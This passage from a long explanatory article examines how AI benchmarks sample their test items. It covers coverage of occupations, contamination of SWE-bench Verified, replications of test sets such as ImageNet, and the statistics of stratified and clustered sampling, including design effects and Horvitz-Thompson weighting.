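| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Six of the 22 families have no covered task. Mercor combined its results with estimates, also from a language model, of the time people spend on each task, and concluded that about 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

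O*NET includes physical work, such as cooking and laying bricks, that no test of a software agent could contain, and this lowers the figure. Mercor also calls the results provisional, because any incomplete list of benchmarks understates coverage by an unknown amount. It limited the number of benchmarks per job family so that software engineering and research would not dominate, which lowers the measured coverage of those fields. It left out tests that the best models have already mastered, so some tasks look uncovered because AI systems already do them well.

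Five items is also a low threshold for coverage. If a system solves 74% of the possible items for a task, its score on five independent items has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. A benchmark that covers a task in Mercor's sense includes some items for it, but would need many more to measure performance on it.

The findings about which tasks benchmarks miss are probably more reliable than the estimates of how many they miss. Mercor found that benchmarks were more likely to cover a task if an earlier study had classed it as exposed to AI, and if people in the occupation earned more in total. For example, the benchmarks have many items on lawyers' work but hardly any on the work of legal secretaries or court clerks, which is similarly exposed. *AI Agents for Human Work*, whose method Mercor adapted, likewise found that agent benchmarks concentrate on programming, although 92.4%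 of employment is in other fields.

If benchmark makers prefer tasks that seem suited to AI, they will tend to select tasks that AI does well on. In Meng's formula, this correlation between selection and success drives the error. A preference for hard items has the opposite effect. Without results on the uncovered tasks, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

O*NET's task list also has gaps. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* reports on a Stanford working paper from October 2026, for which researchers collected workers' own accounts of what they do all day. In six occupations, they found 79 tasks that O*NET does not list. A benchmark could therefore cover every task in O*NET and still miss part of the work.

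### GDPval, a benchmark built from a list of jobs

OpenAI instead used O*NET as a starting point for writing items. To build GDPval, it took the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. From the mostly digital occupations in each sector, it chose those with the highest total pay, 44 in all. Experienced professionals from these occupations wrote tasks based on real products of their work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and other experts reviewed the tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation, and OpenAI aimed to include most of the work activities that O*NET records for each occupation. Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard uses the public part of 220 tasks, or five per occupation.

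This frame is far more explicit than most benchmarks' frames, and readers can tell exactly which occupations it includes. But nothing was selected at random at any stage. Choosing the biggest sectors and then the best-paid occupations within them resembles Hernández-Orallo's naive policy of testing the tasks with the largest weights. It captures a lot of economic value with few occupations but provides no evidence about the other 879. Within each occupation, the professionals decided which parts of their work to turn into tasks. Thirty such tasks may be a good selection of what an accountant does, but the usual error bar cannot show how much they differ from a random selection.

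A plain average over GDPval counts all 44 occupations equally. Since every item belongs to a known occupation, an analyst can reweight the results by employment, total pay or the mix of occupations at a given firm.

For all 44 occupations, OpenAI left out physical work, tasks that depend on talking to other people, and tasks that need confidential data or a company's own software. Each item comes with clear instructions and the files it needs, whereas office workers often have to find out what the client wants and where the figures are. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, examined GDPval and two similar benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

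### Collecting ImageNet's test images again

A benchmark maker who tries to collect a second sample just like the first may not succeed. The best-known attempt involved ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in which researchers had for years used the same 50,000 pictures, in 1,000 categories, to compare image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran the existing classifiers on them.

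They took candidates from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the original images. Online workers saw a category and a grid of pictures and selected those that belonged to the category. The share of workers who select a picture, its selection frequency, is a rough measure of how clearly it shows the thing in question. Recht and colleagues also had workers do this for a sample of the original pictures, whose average selection frequency was 71%. They then assembled three new test sets from the candidates, with a different rule for each:

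| Rule for choosing new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original mix of selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take pictures that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the pictures with the highest selection frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets used the same categories, the same source website and the same workers' judgements. Changing a detail of the selection rule, which most papers would describe in one sentence or leave out, moved the average score by almost 14 points.

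The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new pictures as on the old ones, and each point of improvement on the old pictures corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. This is evidence against the idea that researchers had gradually tuned their classifiers to the old pictures, because the newest models, which came after the most tuning, should then have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder, in some way that their careful matching had not removed.

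Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a large part of the explanation a year later, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Only about ten workers judged each picture, so its selection frequency was a noisy measurement. Matching two collections on a noisy measurement leaves a bias if the collections already differ.

An invented example shows how. Suppose each worker has a 90% chance of selecting a clear picture and a 50% chance of selecting an unclear one. The old collection is 80% clear, while the new pool of candidates is only 40% clear. If ten workers judge each picture, 5.7% of clear pictures and 11.7% of unclear ones will get exactly seven votes. About two-thirds of the old pictures with seven votes are clear, compared with only a quarter of the new ones. Although the two groups have the same vote count, other workers would select the old pictures about 77% of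 the time and the new ones about 60% of the time.

Engstrom and colleagues collected more judgements to correct for this effect. After the correction, about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points either way. Anyone who builds a new version of a benchmark could make the same mistake if they match it to the old one on an estimated difficulty, such as the share of a few models or people who solved each item.

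In *Cold Case*, Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou (2019) reconstructed 50,000 test images of handwritten digits that the makers of the MNIST dataset never released. Researchers had by then tested classifiers on the same 10,000 released digits for 25 years. Error rates on the reconstructed digits differed slightly from the published ones, but the classifiers ranked in broadly the same order.

John Miller and colleagues (2020) made four new test sets for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. On new Wikipedia passages, they found no sign that developers had overfitted to the old test. The average score fell by 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews. In these tests, changing the source of the text affected scores much more than years of reusing the benchmark.

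Results for language models are less reassuring. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people write roughly 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some model families scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, although the scores of the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Bean and colleagues interpret such drops as a likely sign that the models' training data included the old problems.

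Mercor has also extended GDPval with new tasks and published scores on both versions:

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's extended version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |

The new tasks may be harder, which would explain a general fall in scores. Greater difficulty would not so easily explain why Fable 5 ranks last of the five models on the public tasks but first on the new ones. Perhaps the other models benefited more from exposure to the public tasks, or the new tasks require a different mix of skills. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

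### When test items enter the training data

We can infer performance on untested tasks from tested ones only if the system treats both alike. Training on the test items breaks this condition, however well the items were chosen. Suppose the company from the running example publishes its 100 randomly drawn tasks with their solutions, and half of them end up in the next model's training data. The model is no better at coding in general, but it passes 95% of the tasks it has seen. Its expected score on the benchmark is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.74, or 84.5%, while its success rate on the other 9,900 tasks is still 74%.

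In Meng's terms, training after the draw has created a correlation between a task's selection and the model's success on it, so random selection no longer protects the estimate from bias. A larger test doesn't help if the same share of it leaks. But the company could draw 100 new tasks from its private list, and the model would score about 74% on them.

SWE-bench Verified has a harder version of this problem, because its whole sampling frame is public. Its items pair bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects with the fixes that programmers made. Model developers commonly train on such code. OpenAI, which created the Verified set, explained why it would stop reporting scores on it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

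OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every item, in up to fifteen rounds, to see what they could recall. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some items. Given only an item's identification number, Gemini supplied the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

Exposure can also help in less obvious ways. The tests for one item from Django, a widely used web framework, required a parameter with a specific name that the problem description did not state explicitly. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a parameter of this name had probably been added around version 4.1, which it could have learned from Django's release notes. A fresh sample of old bugs from the same projects would have the same weakness, because the model may have seen those projects' history in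 training too, whereas it has not seen the history of a company's private code.

OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 items, those that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each item. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions because they required a particular implementation or checked for something missing from the description. That share can't be applied to the other 362 items, because the audit covered only those that o3 had not solved reliably. Still, the audit found about 82 flawed items, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of those were solvable as described, an excellent programmer who had never seen the fixes would score at most 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months and was already close to that limit.

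The two problems make each other worse. When a test requires a detail that the description omits, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that can only reason about the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible.

The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI may also have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, since leaked items can make competitors look better. But there is also evidence against the benchmark from outside OpenAI. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs and found that neighbouring systems in the top ten differed by less than the errors in the tests.

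OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the items broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the items were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

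These problems have a common cause in the sampling frame, the public project histories from which the items were drawn. Programmers wrote these bug reports and tests for colleagues who could ask questions, and they wrote each test to check one particular change. Public project histories are attractive because they are plentiful and realistic, but a description that was good enough for a colleague may not completely specify a benchmark task.

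### Withheld test data

One remedy is to keep the items secret. In July 2026 NIST (2026) started its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data they never see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that this keeps test data out of training sets, where it would inflate the scores. NIST's *AITE Overview* says NIST will post the results of every submitted system and name the organization that submitted it, so a developer cannot withhold a poor result.

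AITE began with three image tasks: controlling quantum dots (tiny devices used in quantum computing research), checking genetic variants in pictures of the genome, and recognizing events in frames from public safety videos. Withholding the data keeps the model from being more familiar with the tested pictures than with untested ones. It doesn't widen the range of tasks covered, so a good result on the genome task doesn't show how well a model would do other work in genetics. AITE's scores are easier to interpret than GDPval's because its aims are much narrower.

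Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the test items. They could examine SWE-bench Verified item by item and find faulty tests because everything was public. When the data is withheld, they have to trust that the organizer checked the items and described the selection accurately. An organizer can reduce this problem by publishing a random sample of the items as examples and withholding the rest, provided that nobody uses the published items for scores.

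### Tests of whether something can be done at all

Some benchmarks do not need a representative sample. A developer may want to know whether a model can carry out a dangerous task at all, or whether any current system can do something that none has done before. One genuine success is enough to answer either question, even if the task is unusual.

Deliberate selection is then more efficient than a random draw. Suppose the company wants to know whether its system can ever solve a hard task, and the system solves each one with probability 0.20. If an engineer picks ten hard tasks, the chance of seeing at least one solved is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Ten tasks drawn at random from the full 10,000 would include one hard task on average, and the chance of seeing at least one hard task solved would be 18%.

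Testing a model repeatedly on the same task can reveal abilities that it seldom shows. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation of dangerous capabilities in which Mary Phuong and colleagues ran their models many times on the same tasks. The highest scores came from answers that the models produced only rarely. An average over ordinary attempts would have suggested that the models could not do these tasks, but they could do them occasionally, which may be enough to matter for a dangerous capability.

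Purposive items are equally useful for exposing weaknesses. Bean and colleagues recommend adding items that target known weaknesses, such as the same question worded in several ways, because language models sometimes change their answer when only the wording changes. A single clear failure disproves the claim that a system never makes a particular mistake.

Failures are much weaker evidence that something is impossible. A system that solves one hard task in five would fail all ten of the engineer's tasks 11% of the time. A success on a hand-picked task also doesn't show how often the system would succeed in ordinary use.

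## Random, stratified and clustered sampling

To estimate how often a system succeeds, an evaluator needs a sampling policy that gives every item a known chance of entering the test. Survey statisticians have three main kinds. In a simple random sample, every set of n items is equally likely. In a stratified sample, the evaluator sorts the items into groups, called strata, and draws a set number from each. In a cluster sample, the evaluator draws sources, such as code repositories or text passages, and tests either all of their items (one stage) or a random selection of them (two stages). The lecture notes *Inclusion Probabilities Revisited* (2025) give an item's chance of selection under each policy:

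| Policy | An item's chance of selection | The plain average is unbiased if |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random: n of N items | n/N | always |
| Stratified: nₕ of the Nₕ items in stratum h | nₕ/Nₕ | each stratum has its true share of the sample |
| One-stage cluster: all items from k of K sources | k/K | all sources have the same number of items |
| Two-stage cluster: m of the M items in each of k sources | k/K × m/M | all sources have the same number of items |

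### Weighting items by their chance of selection

Items with a better chance of selection than others count for too much in a plain average. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives the example of a survey of job openings that picks large firms more often than small ones. Large firms have more openings, so the average per firm comes out too high. In the company's sample of 34 routine, 33 moderate and 33 hard tasks, the plain average was too low, at 57% instead of 74%.

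The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, published in 1952, corrects this by dividing each result by the item's chance of selection:

estimated score = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/cᵢ, summed over the items in the sample

Here yᵢ is the result on item i (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and cᵢ is its chance of selection. In *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, Strief and Meeden note that the weight 1/cᵢ is usually interpreted as the number of population units that the sampled unit represents. In the company's sample, each routine task represents 6,000/34 ≈ 176 tasks, each moderate one 91 and each hard one 30. The expected number of passes is then 5,400 + 1,800 + 200 = 7,400 out of 10,000, which is the true score.

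We can prove this by rewriting the sum to run over the whole population, multiplying each term by an indicator that is 1 if the item is in the sample and 0 if it is not. Over many samples, this indicator averages cᵢ, which cancels the cᵢ in the denominator and leaves the sum of all the results. The argument works for any policy, however uneven the chances, as long as none of them is zero.

An item that cannot be selected never contributes to the sum, and no other item's weight accounts for it. Suppose the company draws 100 tasks from the 9,000 that have automatic tests. Each sampled task represents 90 tasks, so the estimated total averages 7,200 passes. Dividing by 9,000 gives 80%, and dividing by 10,000 gives 72%, because the missing hard tasks then count as failures. The true rate is 74%, and to get closer to it the company needs information about the hard tasks from outside the sample.

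Unbiased estimates can still be imprecise. In an example from Penn State, three farms produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in total. A statistician draws a farm twice and can get the same one both times. The Horvitz-Thompson estimates of the total average exactly 42, but single estimates range from 17 to 55. Another unbiased estimator, which counts a farm twice if it is drawn twice, ranges only from 30 to 50. Very small chances of selection cause the most imprecision, because an unlikely item gets an enormous weight when it is drawn.

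### Stratified sampling

The company can fix the mix of tasks in advance by treating the three kinds as strata. Let Wₕ be a stratum's share of the population, sₕ the system's success rate in it and nₕ the number of tasks drawn from it. The estimate is the sum of the stratum averages, each multiplied by Wₕ, and its variance is

Σ Wₕ² × sₕ(1 − sₕ)/nₕ, summed over the strata

This ignores the small gain in precision from never drawing a task twice. The evaluator can divide the 100 tasks among the strata in proportion to each stratum's share of the population. Neyman's 1934 paper also gave the division that minimizes the variance, in which each stratum's share is proportional to Wₕ times the standard deviation of its results. Pass-or-fail results vary most when the success rate is near 50%, so this rule moves tasks from the routine stratum to the moderate one.

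| Division of 100 tasks | Routine / moderate / hard | Standard error | Random tasks needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | left to chance | 4.4 points | 100 |
| Equal shares, weighted back | 34 / 33 / 33 | 4.1 points | 116 |
| Proportional | 60 / 30 / 10 | 3.8 points | 135 |
| Neyman | 49 / 40 / 11 | 3.7 points | 143 |

The gain is modest because stratification removes only the variation between kinds of task. In the running example, that variation contributes 0.0504 to the variance of a single result, and chance in the attempts contributes the other 0.1420. If the company averaged ten attempts at each task, the contribution from chance would fall to 0.0142, and stratifying would then cut the standard error from 2.5 points to 1.2. Real tasks of the same kind differ in difficulty, so an actual company would gain less.

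Good strata therefore have widely different success rates. If the system passed 99% of routine tasks, 45% of moderate ones and 11% of hard ones, its true score would still be 74%, but proportional shares would reduce the standard error to 3.0 points. Strata with equal success rates would not reduce the standard error.

Kalton, Brick and Lê show in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* that proportional shares can't lose precision compared with a simple random sample if the strata are large, but other divisions can. In their example, a country has 80% of its people in one region and 20% in the other, and a survey samples 1,000 people from each. If the two regions have the same average and the same spread, the national estimate from these 2,000 people is only as precise as one from 1,471 people chosen at random. Equal shares do better than a random draw in the running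 example only because the three kinds of task are so different.

Neyman's shares are hard to apply in practice because they depend on the success rates that the test is supposed to measure. A bad guess at those rates can reduce precision by more than a good guess improves it. Suppose the company believes that the system passes 99.9% of routine tasks. The rule then assigns only nine tasks to the routine stratum, which makes up 60% of the work, and the standard error rises to 6.3 points. The estimate remains unbiased, but it is much less precise than one from a simple random sample.

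### Strata from predicted results

Useful strata can be based on a model's predicted performance instead of the kind of task. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), Fogliato, Patil and colleagues sorted pictures into ten strata according to predictions of whether an image classifier would be right about each one. The predictions came from the classifier's own confidence or from that of a more accurate model. The researchers then sampled from each stratum and compared the resulting estimates with the classifier's accuracy on the full set.

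Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size matched or beat simple random sampling on every task. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, it needed about a tenth as many labelled pictures for the same precision. On frames from a simulated 3D environment, it needed no fewer. The classifier was about as confident there when it was wrong as when it was right, so the strata hardly differed in accuracy.

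Fogliato and colleagues also tested a difference estimator, which uses the predictions after the sample is drawn. It averages the predictions over all the items, then adds the average gap between result and prediction in the sample (weighted by 1/cᵢ if the chances of selection differ). Suppose the company predicts success rates of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20 for its three kinds of task, for an average of 74%. If a random sample happens to include fifteen hard tasks and the score drops to 71%, the average prediction for that sample also drops to 71%, so the estimate stays at 74%. If all the predictions were ten points too high, the gap would appear in the sample and the estimator would subtract it.

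With these predictions, the difference estimator has a standard error of 3.8 points, the same as proportional strata. The two methods use the same information, so combining them adds little, as Fogliato and colleagues also found in their data. When the predictions were badly calibrated, so that predicted success rates did not match actual ones, the difference estimator was sometimes worse than a plain average. Neyman's shares could also do worse than a simple random draw. The team recommended proportional shares as the default.

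Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, reached a similar conclusion for language models. In part of their data, 19 systems each answered 1,000 questions and cited evidence, which human judges then checked. An automatic checker also scored every answer. The team simulated having only 250 human judgements per system and formed ten strata from the automatic scores. For most systems, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) was between 1.5 and 3 times as large without strata as with them. This advantage disappeared when the team shuffled the automatic scores among the answers. Adding the best possible linear correction after stratifying reduced the error by another 1% to 5%.

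Neyman-style shares, calculated from the automatic scores, reduced mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems. The effects ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the checker scored every answer in the top stratum as almost certainly well supported, so the rule cut that stratum's human judgements from 25 to five. The judges had approved only 77% of those answers. Making the automatic scores less confident before calculating the shares reduced the error in 20 of 27 comparisons.

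Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built this caution into Neyman's rule in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. To estimate a larger model's accuracy, they had a small model answer each question ten times and grouped the questions into strata by how much its answers disagreed. They then added a constant of 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation. A pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so no stratum's sampling rate could be more than 1.67 times another's. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a large knowledge test, sampling each stratum in proportion to its size reduced the mean squared error by about 9% on average compared with a simple random draw. The cautious rule reduced it by 16%, and Neyman's rule with the true standard deviations by 17%.

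The same team had also tried basing each question's chance of selection on the small model's uncertainty and correcting with weights. This did not beat simple random sampling on any of the four benchmarks they tested. Some questions that the small model found easy were uncertain for the larger one. These questions were seldom sampled, but when they were, their huge weights dominated the estimate. Stratified sampling gives all items within a stratum the same weight, which limits the effect of a single bad prediction.

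An evaluator can also estimate the standard deviations during the test and adjust each stratum's share of the items as results come in, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes. But early results then affect which items are chosen later, so pooling all the results can bias the estimate. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used a pilot sample in this way on the 19 systems, their usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

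### Items that share a source

Strata and sources are both groups of items, but they have opposite effects on precision because a stratified sample includes every group, while a cluster sample leaves most out. Carnegie Mellon University's *Cluster Sampling* (2010) gives the usual reason for accepting the lower precision of a cluster sample, which is convenience. A national achievement test in the United States samples whole classrooms because pulling single pupils out of class would be harder and more disruptive. Similarly, once benchmark makers have set up a code repository or written a question template, adding items from it takes little work.

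Further items from the same source also tend to give results similar to the first. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the correlation between the results on two different items from the same source, and roughly the share of the variance in results that lies between sources rather than within them. This ρ is unrelated to the ρ in Meng's formula.

Suppose every result has variance σ², and the evaluator draws k sources with m items from each. The sum of the m results from one source has a variance made up of m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of that source's average:

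(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Averaging over k independently drawn sources divides this by k. A simple random sample with the same number of items, km, would have a variance of σ²/(km). The ratio of the two is the expression in square brackets, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and drawing several items from the same source loses no information. If ρ is 1, the design effect is m, and testing all m items from a source gives no more information than testing one. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect, and it tells us how many independently drawn items would be equally informative.

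Suppose the company draws ten tasks from each of ten repositories, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 100 tasks give about as much precision as 53 independently sampled tasks, and the standard error rises from 4.4 points to 6.0. With 25 tasks from each of four repositories, the design effect is 3.4 and the equivalent number of independent tasks falls to 29. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the same two cases to warn about safety tests whose prompts come from a modest number of templates.

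The intraclass correlation can be far higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation averaged 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40, so the benchmark's thousands of questions provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones. For a model that scores 75%, accounting for this clustering widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. The benchmark therefore could not distinguish three leading models that had scored within a point of one another.

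Adding items from the same sources soon does little to reduce the variance of the score. With k sources and m items from each, that variance is σ² × [ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(km)], where σ² is the variance of individual item scores and ρ is the correlation between scores on items from the same source. More items per source shrink only the second term, so the evaluator has to draw more sources to reduce the first.

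### When the sample uses up much of the pool

The design effect assumes an unlimited supply of sources. Benchmarks often have only a few dozen, and an evaluator who draws most of them has little left to be wrong about. The same formula gives the correction. If an evaluator draws items one after another without replacement, a high result on one makes a high result on the next slightly less likely, so any two have a small negative correlation. Its size follows from the case where the evaluator draws all N items. The average then equals the population average exactly, with no variance, so 1 + (N − 1)ρ must be zero and ρ = −1/(N − 1). For a smaller sample of n items, putting this value into 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives

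(N − n)/(N − 1)

When n items are sampled without replacement from a population of N, the variance of the sample mean is multiplied by the finite population correction, (N − n)/(N − 1). This factor is close to 1 − n/N, the share of the population left out of the sample. For 100 tasks out of 10,000 it is 0.99, so it barely changes the variance. For ten repositories out of twelve it is 0.18.

If the evaluator draws k of K sources and tests every item in them, the finite population correction cancels out of the design effect, because a simple random sample of equal size would take the same fraction of the pool. *Derivation of DEFF for One-Stage Cluster Sampling* shows that the exact design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times a factor close to 1. For a pool of twelve sources with ten items each, the factor is 119/110, or 1.08.

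In a two-stage sample, which draws k of K sources and then m of the M items in each, the finite-population corrections apply separately. The variance between sources is multiplied by 1 − k/K, and the variance between items of the same source is multiplied by 1 − m/M. The variance from chance in the attempts needs no correction, because the number of possible attempts is unlimited. If the evaluator draws every source, so that k = K, the variance between sources no longer adds to the error, and the sources are strata.

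### Ten templates or a hundred

These formulas are decades old, but hardly anyone had checked how well they predict the precision of real AI evaluations. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, November 2026) did, mainly using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems generated by changing details in fixed templates. Qiu had a small mathematics model attempt 20 variants of each of 250 templates, with 64 attempts per variant.

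Qiu then drew 100 problems at a time, always with the same mix of difficulty levels and 16 attempts per problem, but from different numbers of templates. With 1,000 repetitions of each draw, the spread of the scores could be measured directly:

| 100 problems drawn as | Standard error | Usual 95% intervals containing the full-pool score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates × 1 variant | 2.65 points | 99% |
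| 50 templates × 2 variants | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 templates × 5 variants | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 templates × 10 variants | 9.24 points | 51% |

The usual interval was 13 to 14 points wide in every row, because its formula treats the 100 problems as independent. With ten templates, it missed the full-pool score about half the time. With 100 templates, it was wider than necessary because the draw included a large part of the template pool. Differences between templates accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in success rates, so a second variant of the same template added little information.

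Qiu next tested whether an evaluator could have predicted the loss of precision. Each of 20 random splits used the templates derived from 15 original questions as a pilot and those from the other 85 as the test. The pilot gave a typical intraclass correlation of 0.74. With that value, the simple design effect predicts that ten templates will have √(1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 2.8 times the standard error of a hundred. The measured ratio was 3.52, and the corrections for finite pools raised the prediction to 3.49. Predictions from single splits were less accurate, with errors between −13% and +16%.

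An evaluator can use such predictions to plan a test. According to Qiu's figures, an evaluator who wants a standard error of at most 4 points with 100 problems needs 50 templates with two variants each. With only 20 templates, going from five variants per template to ten would reduce the standard error by just 2%. The pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if the evaluator reuses the result.

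### Repositories in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified gave a very different result. It is no longer a good measure of the best coding systems, for the reasons in the previous section, but it is useful for studying sampling because there is a public record of which tasks each system solved. Qiu used the results of 129 submitted systems on its 500 tasks. Differences between the twelve repositories typically accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in results, and 1.2% after adjusting for task difficulty.

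The choice of repositories mattered much less than the choice of templates. The standard error was 7.1 points for 40 tasks drawn at random and 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two repositories, so the second sample was about as precise as 26 random tasks. Five tasks from each of eight repositories had a slightly lower standard error than a random draw. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so drawing eight of them is almost the same as stratifying by repository.

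For this benchmark, published results can serve as the pilot study. From the results of ten randomly chosen systems, Qiu predicted the loss of precision for the typical remaining system to within 3%, as long as the sample included at least two repositories. Three systems were almost enough. Leaving out the corrections for finite pools made the predictions 25% to 35% too high. The predictions apply to a typical system, but individual systems varied, with intraclass correlations from under 0.01 to over 0.07, depending on how unevenly a system performed across repositories.

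Giving every repository the same chance of selection also introduced a bias. Under the plan with two repositories, a task in a repository with 200 tasks is a tenth as likely to be selected as a task in a repository with 20. Small repositories then count for too much in a plain average, which came out 3 to 4 points below the systems' scores on all 500 tasks. Horvitz-Thompson weights can't fully correct this, because repositories with fewer than 20 tasks have no chance of selection. When Qiu drew all 40 tasks from one repository, only three of the twelve repositories were large enough to be eligible. Grouping the drawn tasks by difficulty and reweighting the groups to match the full benchmark removed most of the bias. Another remedy is to select repositories with probability proportional to their size and take the same number of tasks from each, which gives every task in the eligible repositories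 about the same chance of selection.

### Correcting the error bar afterwards

An evaluator who already has results from a few sources can multiply the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect, using a value of ρ from earlier data. On the concentrated samples, Qiu's widened intervals contained the full-pool score 93% to 98% of the time for GSM-Symbolic and 94% to 95% for SWE-bench Verified.

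Estimating the variation between sources from the test itself works less well. A common method, the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly redraws whole sources from those in the sample and records how much the score changes. With ten templates, its intervals contained the full-pool score 85% of the time. With two repositories, they contained it 53% of the time, and with one they never did, because a sample from a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

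The widened intervals failed for pass@16, another common score, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. They contained the full-pool score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Qiu suggests two possible causes but could not separate them. The pilot may have been too small to estimate ρ for this score, since the estimates ranged from 0 to 0.61 across the splits. The simple design effect may leave out features of the sampling plan that matter more for pass@16.

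A mistake in Qiu's first analysis inflated the pass@16 results. GSM-Symbolic contains easier and harder templates derived from the same original question, and the analysis put some of these related templates on opposite sides of the data split. Splitting by original question lowered the pass@16 results but barely changed those for the ordinary score. Anyone who tests a prediction on variants of existing items needs to keep all variants of an item on the same side of the split.

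### A good fit does not prove clustering

Qiu also applied the method to MATH-500, a set of competition problems with no recorded sources. The problems fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. Qiu treated these as sources and repeatedly drew twelve of them, using all the problems in each. The design effect predicted a standard error 3.14 times as large as with a fixed mix, and the measured ratio was 2.87. Widening the intervals raised the share that contained the full-pool score from 58% to 95%.

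The MATH-500 scores varied because some draws had more hard problems or more problems from a difficult subject than others. When Qiu fixed the mix of subjects and levels, the ordinary intervals contained the full-pool score 99% of the time. The design effect fits whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, so it doesn't show that MATH-500 has clusters of related problems. If the evaluator can fix the mix in advance, stratifying makes it unnecessary to widen the intervals.

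*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the fourteen subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters when comparing models with neighbouring ranks. The typical intraclass correlation of the differences was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, that still gives a design effect of nearly 2. For one pair of models, whose gap was concentrated in a few subjects, the design effect was 31.5. These figures apply when judging whether the better model would also lead in subjects that MMLU-Pro leaves out. If the new questions would come from the same fourteen subjects in the same proportions, the subjects are strata, and the differences between them add nothing to the error.

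## Selecting test items for diversity, difficulty or information

An evaluator often knows more about the items than which group they belong to. Task descriptions show which tasks are alike and which look hard, and earlier results show which ones other systems could solve. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes two ways to use this knowledge: information-driven sampling, which selects items that differ from each other, and difficulty-driven sampling, which favors items of a suitable difficulty.

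### Diversity and difficulty

Diversity helps because similar items, such as variants of one template, add little to a test. To select diverse items, the evaluator needs a measure of similarity, or a few features that place each item as a point in a space, so that neighbouring points form clusters.

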